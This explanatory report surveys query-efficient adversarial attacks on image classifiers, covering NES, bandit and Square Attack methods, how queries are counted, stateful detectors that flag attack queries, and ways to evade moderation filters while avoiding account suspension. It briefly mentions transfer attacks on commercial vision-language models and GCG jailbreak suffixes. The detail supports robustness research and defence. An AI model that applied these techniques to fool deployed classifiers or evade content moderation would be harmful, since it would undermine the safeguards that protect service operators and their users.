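# Query-efficient adversarial attacks and limits on how many inputs an attacker can perturb

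## Adversarial perturbations, model queries and perturbed inputs

An adversarial attack causes a machine-learning model to make a mistake by making a small, deliberate change to its input. Most research on such attacks concerns image classifiers, models that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. For example, VGG-19, a widely used object-recognition network, may correctly label a photograph as a tiger cat but label it as a bus after someone makes small, specific changes to the pixel values. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) give this example in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* and note that people often cannot see the change.

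The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates the earliest known attacks to 1988, before modern neural networks. By 2004, researchers had shown that adversarial examples existed for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, two groups, led by Szegedy and Biggio, independently found an effective general method, which treats the search for a harmful change as an optimisation problem.

Attackers face two different limits. They usually have to query a model many times to find a perturbation that works, and they may not be able to query it as often as they like. To do harm, they must also get perturbed inputs into a working system, where they may control only a few of the inputs. An attack may be called "efficient" because it needs fewer queries or because it perturbs fewer inputs. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) uses the word for a method that finds a perturbation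 with fewer queries. *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) uses it for an attack on a self-driving policy that interferes at only a few moments of the drive. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also uses it in this second sense.

### The perturbation and its size

Call the model under attack the victim, and write f for it. The victim receives an input x whose correct label is y. A loss function L measures how badly the victim's output fits that label: the loss is low when the victim gives y a high probability, and it rises as that probability falls. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input and looks for the most damaging one within a size limit ε:

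maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) put the attacker's problem in this form and showed that earlier attacks amount to different ways of solving it. The altered input x + δ is an adversarial example if the victim now mislabels it. A higher loss does not guarantee a wrong label. The probability of y may drop from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing the predicted label, and for some inputs no perturbation within ε succeeds.

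The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of δ. Interpreting a value of ε requires knowing both the norm and the pixel scale. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a limit of ε = 8 under this norm lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 in either direction. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) use ε = 8 in *Defense That Attacks* as shorthand for 8/255, which is the same limit on a scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and shifting all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 12. Changing one value from fully dark to fully bright gives an ℓ2 length of only 1, but that change is many times the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

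All of these norms approximate what a person would notice. Mądry and colleagues chose ℓ∞ as a natural starting point and left richer measures of visual similarity to later work. Under any norm, ε limits how much the attacker can change each input but not how many inputs the attacker can change.

An attacker with access to the model's parameters can use gradients to find adversarial perturbations. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual method, takes a small step in that direction, clips the result back to within ε of the original image, and repeats. The loss has many local maxima, so PGD could get stuck at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. They found that the final losses clustered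 tightly, with no extreme outliers, and conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

The formula above describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the victim returns any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t in advance and lowers the loss for t until the victim returns it. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes, so 999 labels count as success for an untargeted attack and only one for a targeted attack. The targeted goal is therefore strictly harder, but choosing a target during an untargeted attack can still help. Tariolle and Yger observed that untargeted attacks waste effort when the perturbation shifts between wrong classes. Their method fixes the leading wrong class as the target early in the search, which cut the average number of search steps by up to 43% on one standard classifier.

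### What the attacker can observe

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the victim model. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and typically uses the same interface as any customer. NIST calls the cases in between grey-box, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

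An attacker without gradients has to learn from the victim model's outputs. A query is one input sent through a model whose output the attacker observes, and q is the number of victim queries used to build the perturbation for one input. A query budget is the maximum number of victim queries the attacker may make. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) applies the budget to each input separately, as is common, and counts the attack on an input as a failure if the budget runs out before the attack succeeds. Researchers do not always agree on which queries to count.

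How much an attacker learns from a query depends on what the victim model returns. Under score feedback it returns probabilities or other numerical scores, and under label feedback it returns only the chosen class. Suppose the model gives an image 0.70 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog", and a small change to the image moves the scores to 0.68 and 0.22. Many attackers track the gap between the top two probabilities, as *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes. Here the gap has shrunk from 0.50 to 0.46, so the change is worth keeping. With label feedback, the model would return "cat" both times, and the attacker would learn only that the predicted class had not changed.

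For this reason, many attacks under label feedback start from an input that the victim already misclassifies, however different it looks from the original, and then reduce its distance from the original while keeping the label wrong. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, gives the general form of label-based attacks as minimising this distance subject to the label being wrong. An attack succeeds if it gets the distance below ε before the queries run out.

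The feedback an attacker receives can greatly affect how many queries an attack needs. In an early experiment, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) ran targeted attacks on one ImageNet classifier, keeping ε fixed and varying only what the attacker could read. With probabilities for every class, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and took a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its probability, the median rose to 49,624. With the top label alone, it reached 2.7 million, more than 230 times the first figure, and success fell to 90%. Later attacks use far fewer queries. Shukla and colleagues designed their label-only attack for budgets under 1,000 queries, and NIST gives the same figure as typical for recent methods. The drop is not a clean measure of progress because the attacks did not all have the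 same goal or target the same model, but it is large enough to leave little doubt that attacks have become more query-efficient.

Real services often fall between the two kinds of feedback. When Ilyas and colleagues wrote, Google's commercial image-recognition service returned scores for a varying number of top classes, and the scores did not add up to one. The operator can also alter the feedback. Javeri and colleagues propose a defence that keeps the victim model's top label but adjusts the probabilities, so that an attacker who estimates a gradient from them gets a misleading direction.

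An attacker can also avoid querying the victim model by using a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker holds. Because the attacker has the surrogate's parameters, white-box methods such as PGD work on it directly. The attacker then gives the finished image to the victim and relies on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples built on one model to mislead another. Awad and colleagues define the pure form of this attack as one that makes zero queries to the victim while generating the examples. Some surrogate attacks do query the victim, because the attacker first trains the surrogate on the victim's outputs.

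Transfer attacks work against current commercial systems. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) attacked models that take both images and text. It altered each source image until four open image encoders, the surrogates, placed it close to a chosen target image, then asked the commercial model to describe the result. An attack succeeded if OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, itself one of the victims, judged that the description matched the target. On 100 image pairs at ε = 16/255, the attack success rate (the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal within its limits) was 60% on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. At ε = 4/255, every transfer attack tested stayed weak on the two OpenAI models. Constructing each image took no victim queries but about 12,000 gradient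 computations on the surrogates (300 steps, ten crops per step and four surrogates), so a query count has to specify which model was queried.

### Construction and deployment

Everything so far belongs to construction, the stage in which the attacker searches for a perturbation. Deployment is the stage in which perturbed inputs reach the working system and are meant to do harm. The two stages call for different powers. In its list of attacker capabilities NIST has one entry for query access, the ability to submit inputs and read the predictions, and another for control over the data that the model receives in use. Anyone with an account can query a cloud service. Far fewer people can alter the camera images on their way to a car's control system, and someone who can do that may have no means of reading the controller's answers. (NIST itself uses "deployment stage" more broadly, for the whole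 life of a model after training, which takes in both activities.)

A deployed system receives n inputs, and the attacker may alter at most k of them. Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues study this limit for streaming data in *Online Adversarial Attacks* (2021). Their attacker sits between a sensor and a controller, sees each input once, and must immediately decide whether to attack it. The attacker tries to choose the set of at most k inputs on which the victim's total loss is largest. A separate limit on the size of each perturbation still applies.

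Mladenovic and colleagues argue that an attacker would perturb only k of n inputs mainly to avoid detection. Some defences keep a record of past inputs, so each further attack raises the chance that the operator notices and blocks the rest. Perturbing every input may also take too much computation when n is large. They compare this limit to the limit on perturbation size, since in both cases the attacker settles for a fraction of the largest possible change. The attacker has some control over n, for example by becoming active only while a car passes a particular place. In other settings, k may be the number of inputs the attacker can reach.

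Fan and colleagues limit both the size of each perturbation and the number of perturbed inputs in an attack on a driving policy, which receives an observation at every time step. A switch, set to 1 or 0, determines whether the attacker perturbs each observation. Each perturbation must stay within ε, and the sum of the switches must stay within a fixed total. This total corresponds to k, and the length of the drive corresponds to n. In simulated left turns across traffic, their attack caused collisions in more than 90% of runs in most settings, with about three attacked steps per run. Neither constraint limits the number of queries to the policy.

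### An invented example: 10,000 images, 20 of them altered

Suppose a system receives 10,000 images and an attacker may alter 20 of them. The attacker can query the victim model and builds a separate perturbation for each of the 20 images. An older method needs 500 queries per image, or 20 × 500 = 10,000 in total. A newer method needs 50 per image, or 1,000 in total.

| | Older method | Newer method |
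|---|---|---|
| Perturbation size, ε | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Queries per input, q | 500 | 50 |
| Victim queries for construction, k × q | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Images the attacker may alter, k | 20 | 20 |
| Images the system receives, n | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The newer method needs a tenth as many queries to construct an adversarial image, but the attacker may still alter only 20 images. If the attack success rate is 90% with either method, the attack causes the system to mislabel 18 images, or 0.18% of those it receives. A paper on the newer method would report the 90% success rate and the 50 queries, neither of which depends on n.

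The product k × q assumes that every image needs its own search. But one search could be enough for all 20 images if it finds a universal perturbation, which NIST describes as a single pattern that causes errors when an attacker adds it to most images.

In the table, saving queries does not relax the limit of 20. But an attacker with 10,000 queries could use the newer method to prepare 200 candidate images and submit the 20 most damaging. An attacker with only 1,000 queries could have prepared just two images with the older method, well short of the 20 allowed. Whether saving queries loosens the limit in either case, or only helps the attacker make better use of it, depends on why the limit was set at 20.

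## How queries are counted and why they are limited

In the example of 10,000 images, a query meant sending one image to the victim and getting one answer back. Authors have also used the word "query" for runs on a surrogate, whole batches of images and gradient computations, so two papers that both report "500 queries" may have measured different things.

### What counts as one query

An attack's query count can be very large even when none of the counted queries go to the victim. *SmoothLLM* (2023), a paper on defending language models, used an attack called GCG for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, which it counted as 256,000 queries for each finished attack text. This figure is slightly low because it leaves out a run that computes the loss. GCG needs the model's parameters, so *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) could report direct results for it only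 on two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2. An attacker who builds the text on one of these models and then sends it to a commercial chatbot has run the open model, called the surrogate, about 256,000 times without querying the victim during construction. If the open model is itself the victim, the same runs count as victim queries, although no provider can charge for them or block them.

The distinction matters most for attacks that use both kinds of model. *Query Attack by Multi-Identity Surrogates* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes QueryNet, in which surrogates propose several altered versions of an image and pick the most promising one to send to the victim. The paper's query budget covers only queries to the victim. Against one classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, QueryNet averaged 9.5 victim queries per image, compared with 70 for the random-search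 method of *Square Attack* (2019). The 9.5 excludes all computation on the surrogates but includes the victim queries used to train them, because QueryNet trains only on answers it has already received. Other attackers first send the victim a separate set of images to label, and *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) uses the size of that set as a measure of the attacker's effort.

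Queries are also harder to count when an attack sends inputs in batches, because one call to the victim then tests several inputs. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) presents RIBA, an attack on victims that return scores. RIBA samples a perturbation from a probability distribution and tests it on the victim. It uses the scores to train a small network that predicts how well other perturbations would work, then uses those predictions to improve the distribution before it queries the victim again. On 200 CIFAR-10 images, sending eight samples per call instead of one reduced the average number of calls from 107 to 24.

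But 24 calls of eight images are 192 queries, nearly 80% more than before. With batches of 64, RIBA needed only 13 calls, but they carried 832 images. The total rises because RIBA draws every image in a batch from the distribution as it stood before the batch, so the victim's output for the first image cannot inform the choice of the eighth. This report therefore counts a batch of eight as eight queries. Both numbers are worth reporting, because a service that charges per image would charge more for the batched attack, while one that caps requests per minute would let it finish sooner. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) counts "candidate-evaluation rounds". Each round tests at most one candidate for any given image, so for that image a round is one query, unlike a batch.

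White-box research counts queries in forward and backward passes. A forward pass runs an input through the model to get an output, and a backward pass then computes the gradient. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) counts each pass as a query because earlier papers compared attacks at equal numbers of iterations, although some attacks use two passes per iteration and others use more on restarts or on tuning their own settings. The benchmark wraps the model in a counter that stops an attack when it reaches its query limit. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) keeps this unit for groups of attacks, with one cap on each attack and another on the whole group.

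A remote service that returns only predictions offers no backward pass, so these totals measure computation and are a poor measure of access to a victim model. Mixing the units can distort a comparison. Krone and colleagues tested RIBA and PGD on a classifier trained to resist attacks, and both succeeded on 18% of images. They treated PGD's limit of 10,000 steps as equal to RIBA's limit of 10,000 queries, but PGD could use up to 20,000 queries as AttackBench counts them.

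Even a consistent count of queries to the victim model doesn't measure the attacker's own computation. Gupta and colleagues ran their attack, which draws small rectangles on the image, and an older one called IMPACT on the same hardware. Their attack averaged 796 queries per image and took 0.22 seconds per image, while IMPACT averaged 839 queries and took 22.53 seconds.

### Queries needed and queries allowed

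Experimenters measure how many queries an attack needs, but they choose the query budget, and a success rate means little without it. *Back in Black* (2021) gives the example of two attacks on the same ImageNet classifier, Square Attack and ZO-ADMM, with published success rates of 92.2% and 100%. Only Square Attack had to succeed within a fixed number of queries, so the two rates don't show which attack is better. *GRAPE* (2026) reports both the number of queries to the first success and the success rate under a fixed budget.

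The average query count also depends on how failed attempts are counted. Many papers leave them out, which can make a weak attack look efficient, because an attack that succeeds only on easy images has only low query counts in its average. In the invented table below, two attacks try the same five images with a budget of 1,000 queries per image.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Average over successes | Average, failures counted as 1,000 |
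|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 100 | 100 | failed | failed | failed | 100 | 640 |
| Attack B | 80 | 90 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 394 | 394 |

Attack B does better on every image, yet its average query count over successes is almost four times as high because it includes images 3, 4 and 5, which Attack A failed to solve.

The same reversal appears in real data. Li, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, warn that averages over successes give a false impression of attacks with low success rates, and they report averages over all images as well. With a budget of 2,000 queries against a ResNet-50 classifier, an older attack, Bandits, averaged 409 queries on its successes, and their attack, PPBA, averaged 427. But PPBA succeeded on 96.6% of images and Bandits on 84.9%, and over all images PPBA averaged 481 queries and Bandits 648.

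Small differences in success rate matter when the query budget is large. Krone and colleagues average queries over successful attacks only. Against the ImageNet classifier Inception-v3, they report 221 queries for Square Attack and 239 for RIBA, with success rates of 99.6% and 99.2%. Counting each failure as the full budget of 10,000 queries raises these averages to about 260 and 317, which triples the gap because RIBA fails on four more images per thousand.

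Counting each failed attack as using the full query limit is fairer, but it makes the result depend on the limit the experimenter chooses. Gupta and colleagues count failures this way. When they raised the limit from 5,000 to 10,000 in one untargeted test, their attack's success rate rose from 90.0% to 92.8% and its average from 1,045 to 1,469 queries. The average rose because the attack solved a few more hard images and each remaining failure counted for twice as many queries, not because the attack had become less efficient. In a targeted test with 31.8% success, the average was 8,183 queries, of which 6,820 came from failures. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), which also counts failures as 10,000 queries, notes that the median equals the limit itself whenever fewer than half the attacks succeed.

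A curve of success against queries avoids the problem. For each query budget b, it shows the share of images that the attack has solved with b queries or fewer. A failed image never counts as solved, so nobody has to decide how many queries to assign it. In the invented example, Attack B has solved two images by 90 queries and Attack A has solved none. By 100 queries each has solved two, and by 800 Attack B has solved all five while Attack A still has two. Readers can compare the attacks at whatever budget applies to them.

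Li and colleagues also measure the area under this curve. The area turns out to carry the same information as the average over all images. An image solved after t queries adds a strip of length Q − t to the area, where Q is the budget, and a failure adds nothing, so

area under the curve = Q − (average queries, with failures counted as Q)

For PPBA that gives 2,000 − 481 = 1,519, and the published area is 1,519.6. The curve's shape also shows differences that a single average would hide. *Square Attack* used such curves to show that an older method, SimBA, eventually stops improving because it cannot undo its early choices. In Krone and colleagues' test on Inception-v3, Square Attack needed a median of 31 queries and RIBA needed 66, but on the hardest 5% of images Square Attack averaged 2,779 queries and RIBA averaged 2,069.

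Attacks that use only the model's predicted labels often need a different curve. These attacks move the adversarial image closer to the original, so Zheng and colleagues plot the remaining distance against the number of queries.

### Price, rate limits and detection

Gupta and colleagues give three reasons for saving queries, which are that each query takes time, that it may cost money, and that services impose rate limits. In 2020 Li and colleagues paid $1.50 per 1,000 queries to use Google's image-recognition service, and they tested only 50 images because of the price. Their successful attacks averaged 314 queries, or about 47 cents per image. At that price, the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues, which took a median of 2.7 million queries, would have cost about $4,000 per image. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) skipped some comparisons on a commercial service because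 the older attacks might have cost up to $150 per image.

Prices alone would now allow quite long searches, but detection may set a much tighter limit. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) observed that an attacker who refines one image sends the victim many near-copies of it. Their detector keeps a history of each account's queries. A neural network reduces every image to a short list of numbers, with similar lists for images that look alike, and the detector uses these lists to measure the average distance from each new query to its nearest neighbours in the history. If the distance falls below a threshold, the operator cancels the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images, sent in random order, would raise an alarm.

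Chen, Carlini and Wagner measure their defence by the number of accounts an attacker loses before succeeding, rather than by the number of queries. They assume that the attacker can open as many accounts as necessary, but that each one requires something such as a fee or a valid phone number. Their method cannot detect an attack built entirely on a surrogate model, because such an attack produces no history of similar queries.

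*Blacklight* (2020) criticised this first detector for clearing its history after every alarm, which let most of an attack's queries pass. Blacklight instead compares fingerprints of small pieces of each image with those in a database shared by all accounts. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), defences of this kind cut the success rate of leading attacks to as low as 0%.

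Attacks are harder to identify because innocent users also send similar images, such as the thousands produced by a fixed security camera. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity*, mixed the first 50 queries of various attacks with ordinary pictures and camera stills. On ImageNet, Blacklight with its standard settings caught 91% of attack queries, but its false-positive rate was 0.42, mostly because of the stills. Retuning removed the false alarms but cut detection to 54%.

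Lee and colleagues add a second test for runs of at least 15 similar queries. They track the probability the victim gave to the first image's class across the run. For camera stills, this probability should vary without a pattern. In an attack, it drifts because each query builds on earlier answers. A standard statistical test for correlation over time distinguishes the two cases. The operator can apply it even when customers see only labels, since the operator always has the scores. On ImageNet, the combined method detected attack queries at a rate of 1.00, with a false-positive rate of 0.06. Attackers can adapt their queries to avoid some detectors, but Lee and colleagues report that theirs withstood one such adaptive attack.

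On average, the method identified an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. According to Lee and colleagues, label-only attacks often need up to tens of thousands of similar queries. An operator who ran such a detector and promptly closed flagged accounts would therefore limit attackers to far fewer queries than prices do, at least for attacks that refine one image through one account.

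### When some queries cost more than others

So far every query has counted equally, but a moderation system may punish only some of them. Suppose a filter for explicit content blocks an image, and an attacker wants a slightly altered version that passes. Each attempt that the filter still blocks counts as a violation, while an attempt that passes brings almost no penalty. *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2026) studies label-only attacks under such conditions.

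An earlier version of their paper, *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), uses the social network X as an example. An account there could make 2,400 posts a day but faced suspension after roughly 5 to 10 violations. About half the queries in ordinary label-only attacks are blocked, so with a limit of ten violations the account would last about 20 posts. Earlier "stealthy" attacks avoided violations even when this took far more permitted queries, and could make a million permitted queries for every 100 blocked ones. At ten violations per account, the 100 blocked queries use up 10 accounts. If the attacker also needs a new account whenever the daily posting limit runs out, the million permitted queries use up about 400.

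Salmani and colleagues therefore minimise a total:

total cost = c\* × (queries that still get the original label) + 1 × (all other queries)

The number c\* is how many low-penalty queries count as much as one high-penalty query. It is implicitly 1 in ordinary attacks and infinite in stealthy ones.

Label-only attacks repeatedly search along a path between the original image and a misclassified one for the point where the label changes. Binary search always tests the middle of the remaining interval. This minimises the expected number of queries if the label change is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, but about half the tests return the original label, and each of those counts as c\* queries. Salmani and colleagues instead split the interval in the ratio 1 to c\*, testing a point close to the misclassified end.

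When c\* = 9, the new rule tests a point one tenth of the way along the interval from the misclassified end. Nine times in ten the image is still misclassified, so the query costs 1 and rules out a tenth of the interval. One time in ten the original label returns, which costs 9 but rules out nine tenths. The average cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 per query, against 5 for binary search. Each query narrows the interval less than a halving does, so matching one halving takes about 2.1 queries and costs about 3.8, compared with 5 for binary search. The advantage grows with c\*. In a test at c\* = 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as the new rule.

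The second change concerns sampling. Many label-only attacks estimate which way the boundary faces by testing random points around a point on it. Again, about half of those tests fall on the original image's side, where each query counts more against the attacker. Salmani and colleagues move the centre of the sample into the misclassified region, so that most tests fall there instead. They then give more weight to the few answers from the original side. If 90% of the tests fall in the misclassified region, each of those answers has weight 0.1 and each of the others has weight 0.9, so the two groups have equal total weight. Moving the centre further puts fewer tests on the original side, which lowers the attacker's total count but gives less information about where the boundary lies. Salmani and colleagues calculate the best distance numerically, assuming that the boundary is nearly flat close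 by.

The benefit was measured as the size of the perturbation left after a fixed total cost. With c\* = 1,000 and a total of 250,000, the label-only attack HopSkipJump left a median ℓ2 distance of 23.7 on one ImageNet classifier. The new search rule alone reduced this to 19.1, the new sampling rule alone to 14.6, and both together to 12.3. Sampling matters more because attacks of this type use most of their queries for it. At c\* = 2, the two changes together reduced the distance only from 2.24 to 2.13, and for some other attacks, adding the search rule to the sampling rule made the result slightly worse.

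The 2026 version reports a reduction of up to 40% in the perturbation norm. This is not a 40% saving in queries, although an attack that gets closer to the original for the same penalty will also reach a given ε with a smaller total penalty. The new attacks also beat a stealthy version of HopSkipJump when only the heavily penalised queries counted, which is the case the stealthy attack was designed for. However, the model uses only two penalty levels. A real moderation system might penalise some wrong classes more than others, or respond more severely when its confidence is high, and Salmani and colleagues leave those cases to future work.

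## Saving queries when the model returns scores

An attacker with score feedback can't compute the gradient of the loss but can measure it, by changing the image slightly and reading how the scores move. Write L(x) for the victim's loss on image x, and let eᵢ stand for a change of one unit to the i-th value of the image and to nothing else. For a small step h, the slope of the loss along that value is approximately

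[L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

This method, called finite differences, takes two queries per value. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so one gradient estimate takes 301,056 queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. A one-sided version compares every altered image with the same original, so it takes one query per value plus one for the original. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) reports that this still takes 268,204 queries per estimate for Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes larger images. ZOO, a 2017 attack, was the first to use finite differences. Even with several shortcuts, it needed hundreds of thousands of queries on ImageNet.

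### Measuring random directions

Natural evolution strategies (NES), which Ilyas and colleagues brought to adversarial attacks in 2018, change every value of the image at once. The attacker draws a list of random numbers δ, one for each value, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and queries the victim at θ = x + σδ, where σ is a small constant. The aim is to raise the average loss over such noisy copies of x. If π(θ|x) is the probability density of θ, the gradient of that average is

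∇ₓ ∫ L(θ) π(θ|x) dθ = ∫ L(θ) π(θ|x) ∇ₓ log π(θ|x) dθ

because ∇π = π ∇log π. For normal noise, ∇ₓ log π(θ|x) = (θ − x)/σ² = δ/σ. The gradient is therefore the average of L(x + σδ)·δ/σ, which an attacker can estimate from losses alone. Ilyas and colleagues draw the noise in opposite pairs, δ and −δ. With m pairs the estimate is

ĝ = (1 / 2mσ) Σ [L(x + σδᵢ) − L(x − σδᵢ)] δᵢ

and it costs 2m queries. The pairing matters because L(x) itself, which contains no information about direction, cancels out of each difference. What remains is roughly the slope of the loss along δᵢ, multiplied by δᵢ. The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step with the estimate in place of the gradient:

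x ← clip(x + η·sign(ĝ))

Here η is the step size.

With few pairs, the estimate is very noisy. For an image with d values and m pairs of queries, the cosine similarity between ĝ and the true gradient (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated) is about √(m/(m + d)). For a 224 × 224 image, this is about 0.013 with 50 queries and 0.026 with 200, so four times the queries only double the similarity. An attacker with 10,000 queries could take 200 steps at 50 queries each or 50 steps at 200 each. The noisier 50-query estimate is often good enough, because the errors of separate steps tend to cancel while the small correct part adds up.

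*Prior Convictions* tested how much error in the gradient an attack can tolerate. The experiment gave a single-step attack the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient's entries and random signs for the rest, so about 60% of the signs were right. At ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 60% of ImageNet images.

The same paper proved that when queries are far fewer than dimensions, the NES estimate of the gradient is almost as good as the least-squares estimate, which has the smallest error possible without prior knowledge of the gradient. Any large further saving in queries therefore had to come from prior knowledge or from methods that don't use the gradient.

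### Searching fewer dimensions

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and Ilyas and colleagues found that they tend to have similar gradients too. An attacker can therefore divide the image into tiles and estimate one number per tile and colour channel. Tiles of 4 × 4 pixels reduce the number of values to estimate from 150,528 to 9,408. By the formula above, 50 queries then give an alignment of about 0.05 with the tiled gradient, four times the earlier figure. Part of that gain is lost because the tiled gradient is a blurred version of the real one, but tiling still improves alignment with the real gradient as long as the cosine similarity between the two is above one quarter. On 5,000 ImageNet images, that similarity stayed relatively high even for large tiles.

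Other attacks search the internal variables of a neural network that generates images. AutoZOOM, for example, uses a network that compresses images to a shorter list of numbers, and adds its noise to that list. *Improving Query Efficiency of Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) applies the NES update to the variables of a network trained to reconstruct ordinary pictures. One version of this attack has 128 variables for every pixel, far more numbers than the image contains. It still saves queries because the network can reconstruct adversarial images but not images with plain random noise, so fewer of the candidates are useless.

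A generator that produces realistic images can also make an attack harder. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) gives an example with a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in many steps. On artificial data, an attack using NES with eight queries per step fooled the victim in only 10% of 100 runs, because each denoising step pulled the sample back towards its original class.

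### Reusing earlier estimates

NES discards its estimate after each step and starts again. Yet the image has barely changed, and neither has the gradient: along the path of an NES attack on ImageNet images, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Ilyas and colleagues exploit this with a method from bandit optimisation, the study of repeated choices where the player learns only the result of the option chosen. The attack carries a running estimate v of the gradient from step to step. In each round it draws one random direction u and tests whether v would improve by leaning towards u or away from it:

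v ← v + η · [L(x + h(v + su)) − L(x + h(v − su))] / (hs) · u

Here h and s are small constants. If leaning towards u raises the loss more, v moves towards u. The image then moves one step along v. Because v already holds what the attacker learned in earlier rounds, each round takes two queries, where NES might use 50. An attacker can also store v at the resolution of the tiles to combine both savings.

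The paper tested this against Inception-v3 on 10,000 ImageNet images, with an ℓ∞ limit and a cap of 10,000 queries. NES failed on 22.2% of images, the bandit method on 11.6%, and the bandit method with tiles on 4.6%. Successful attacks averaged 1,735, 1,781 and 1,117 queries respectively, but these averages understate the gain because the bandit method also succeeded on harder images. On the images where NES succeeded, the bandit method averaged 1,214 queries without tiles and 703 with them.

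### Replacing the gradient with random search

The attacks so far spend queries on measuring a slope and then move. *Square Attack*, published by Andriushchenko and colleagues, spends each query on a finished candidate. It uses the margin M(x), the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, which is negative once the attack has succeeded. The attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted up or down by the full ε in every colour channel. It then repeats the following:

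1. Pick a square at a random position and draw a random sign for each colour channel.
2. Set the perturbation inside the square to +ε or −ε accordingly, giving a new image x′.
3. Query the victim on x′. If M(x′) < M(x), replace x with x′; otherwise keep x.

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. In a 224 × 224 image, they start at 50 pixels a side, drop to 35 after ten queries, and end at 3 if the attack is still running after 8,000 queries.

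This simple rule saves queries partly because successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually change almost every value by the full ε, so the attacker can ignore smaller changes and choose only signs. Square-shaped changes also help because convolutional networks apply small square filters to an image. Among all shapes of a given area, a square contains the most positions for such a filter, so it can fully disturb the most filter outputs.

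An ablation tested each choice on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-50 as the victim, ε = 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries. Every variant succeeded on all the images. Changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into a square cut the average to 153, and giving each colour channel one sign across the square cut it to 73. Starting the final attack from random noise instead of stripes raised its average from 73 to 91 queries and its median from 11 to 26. On VGG-16, the median with stripes was 1, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images.

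Random search also has an advantage over estimated gradients against defences that make the gradient flat or misleading without removing the adversarial examples, an effect called gradient masking. On one such model for handwritten digits, with an ℓ2 limit of 2.5, PGD with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 36.0%, the bandit attack reduced it to 32.4%, and one run of *Square Attack* reduced it to 2.4%.

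For Inception-v3 at ε = 0.05 and the same cap, it averaged 197 queries with 0.3% failures. Across the three networks tested, SignHunter came closest to it in average queries. SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient, first for large blocks of the image and then for smaller ones, and it averaged 471 queries on Inception-v3 with 1.0% failures. In the same comparison, Bandits averaged 957 queries with 3.4% failures, though its own paper reported 1,117 and 4.6% for the same type of network. Such a large difference between two tests of the same attack is a reason to compare methods only within a single study.

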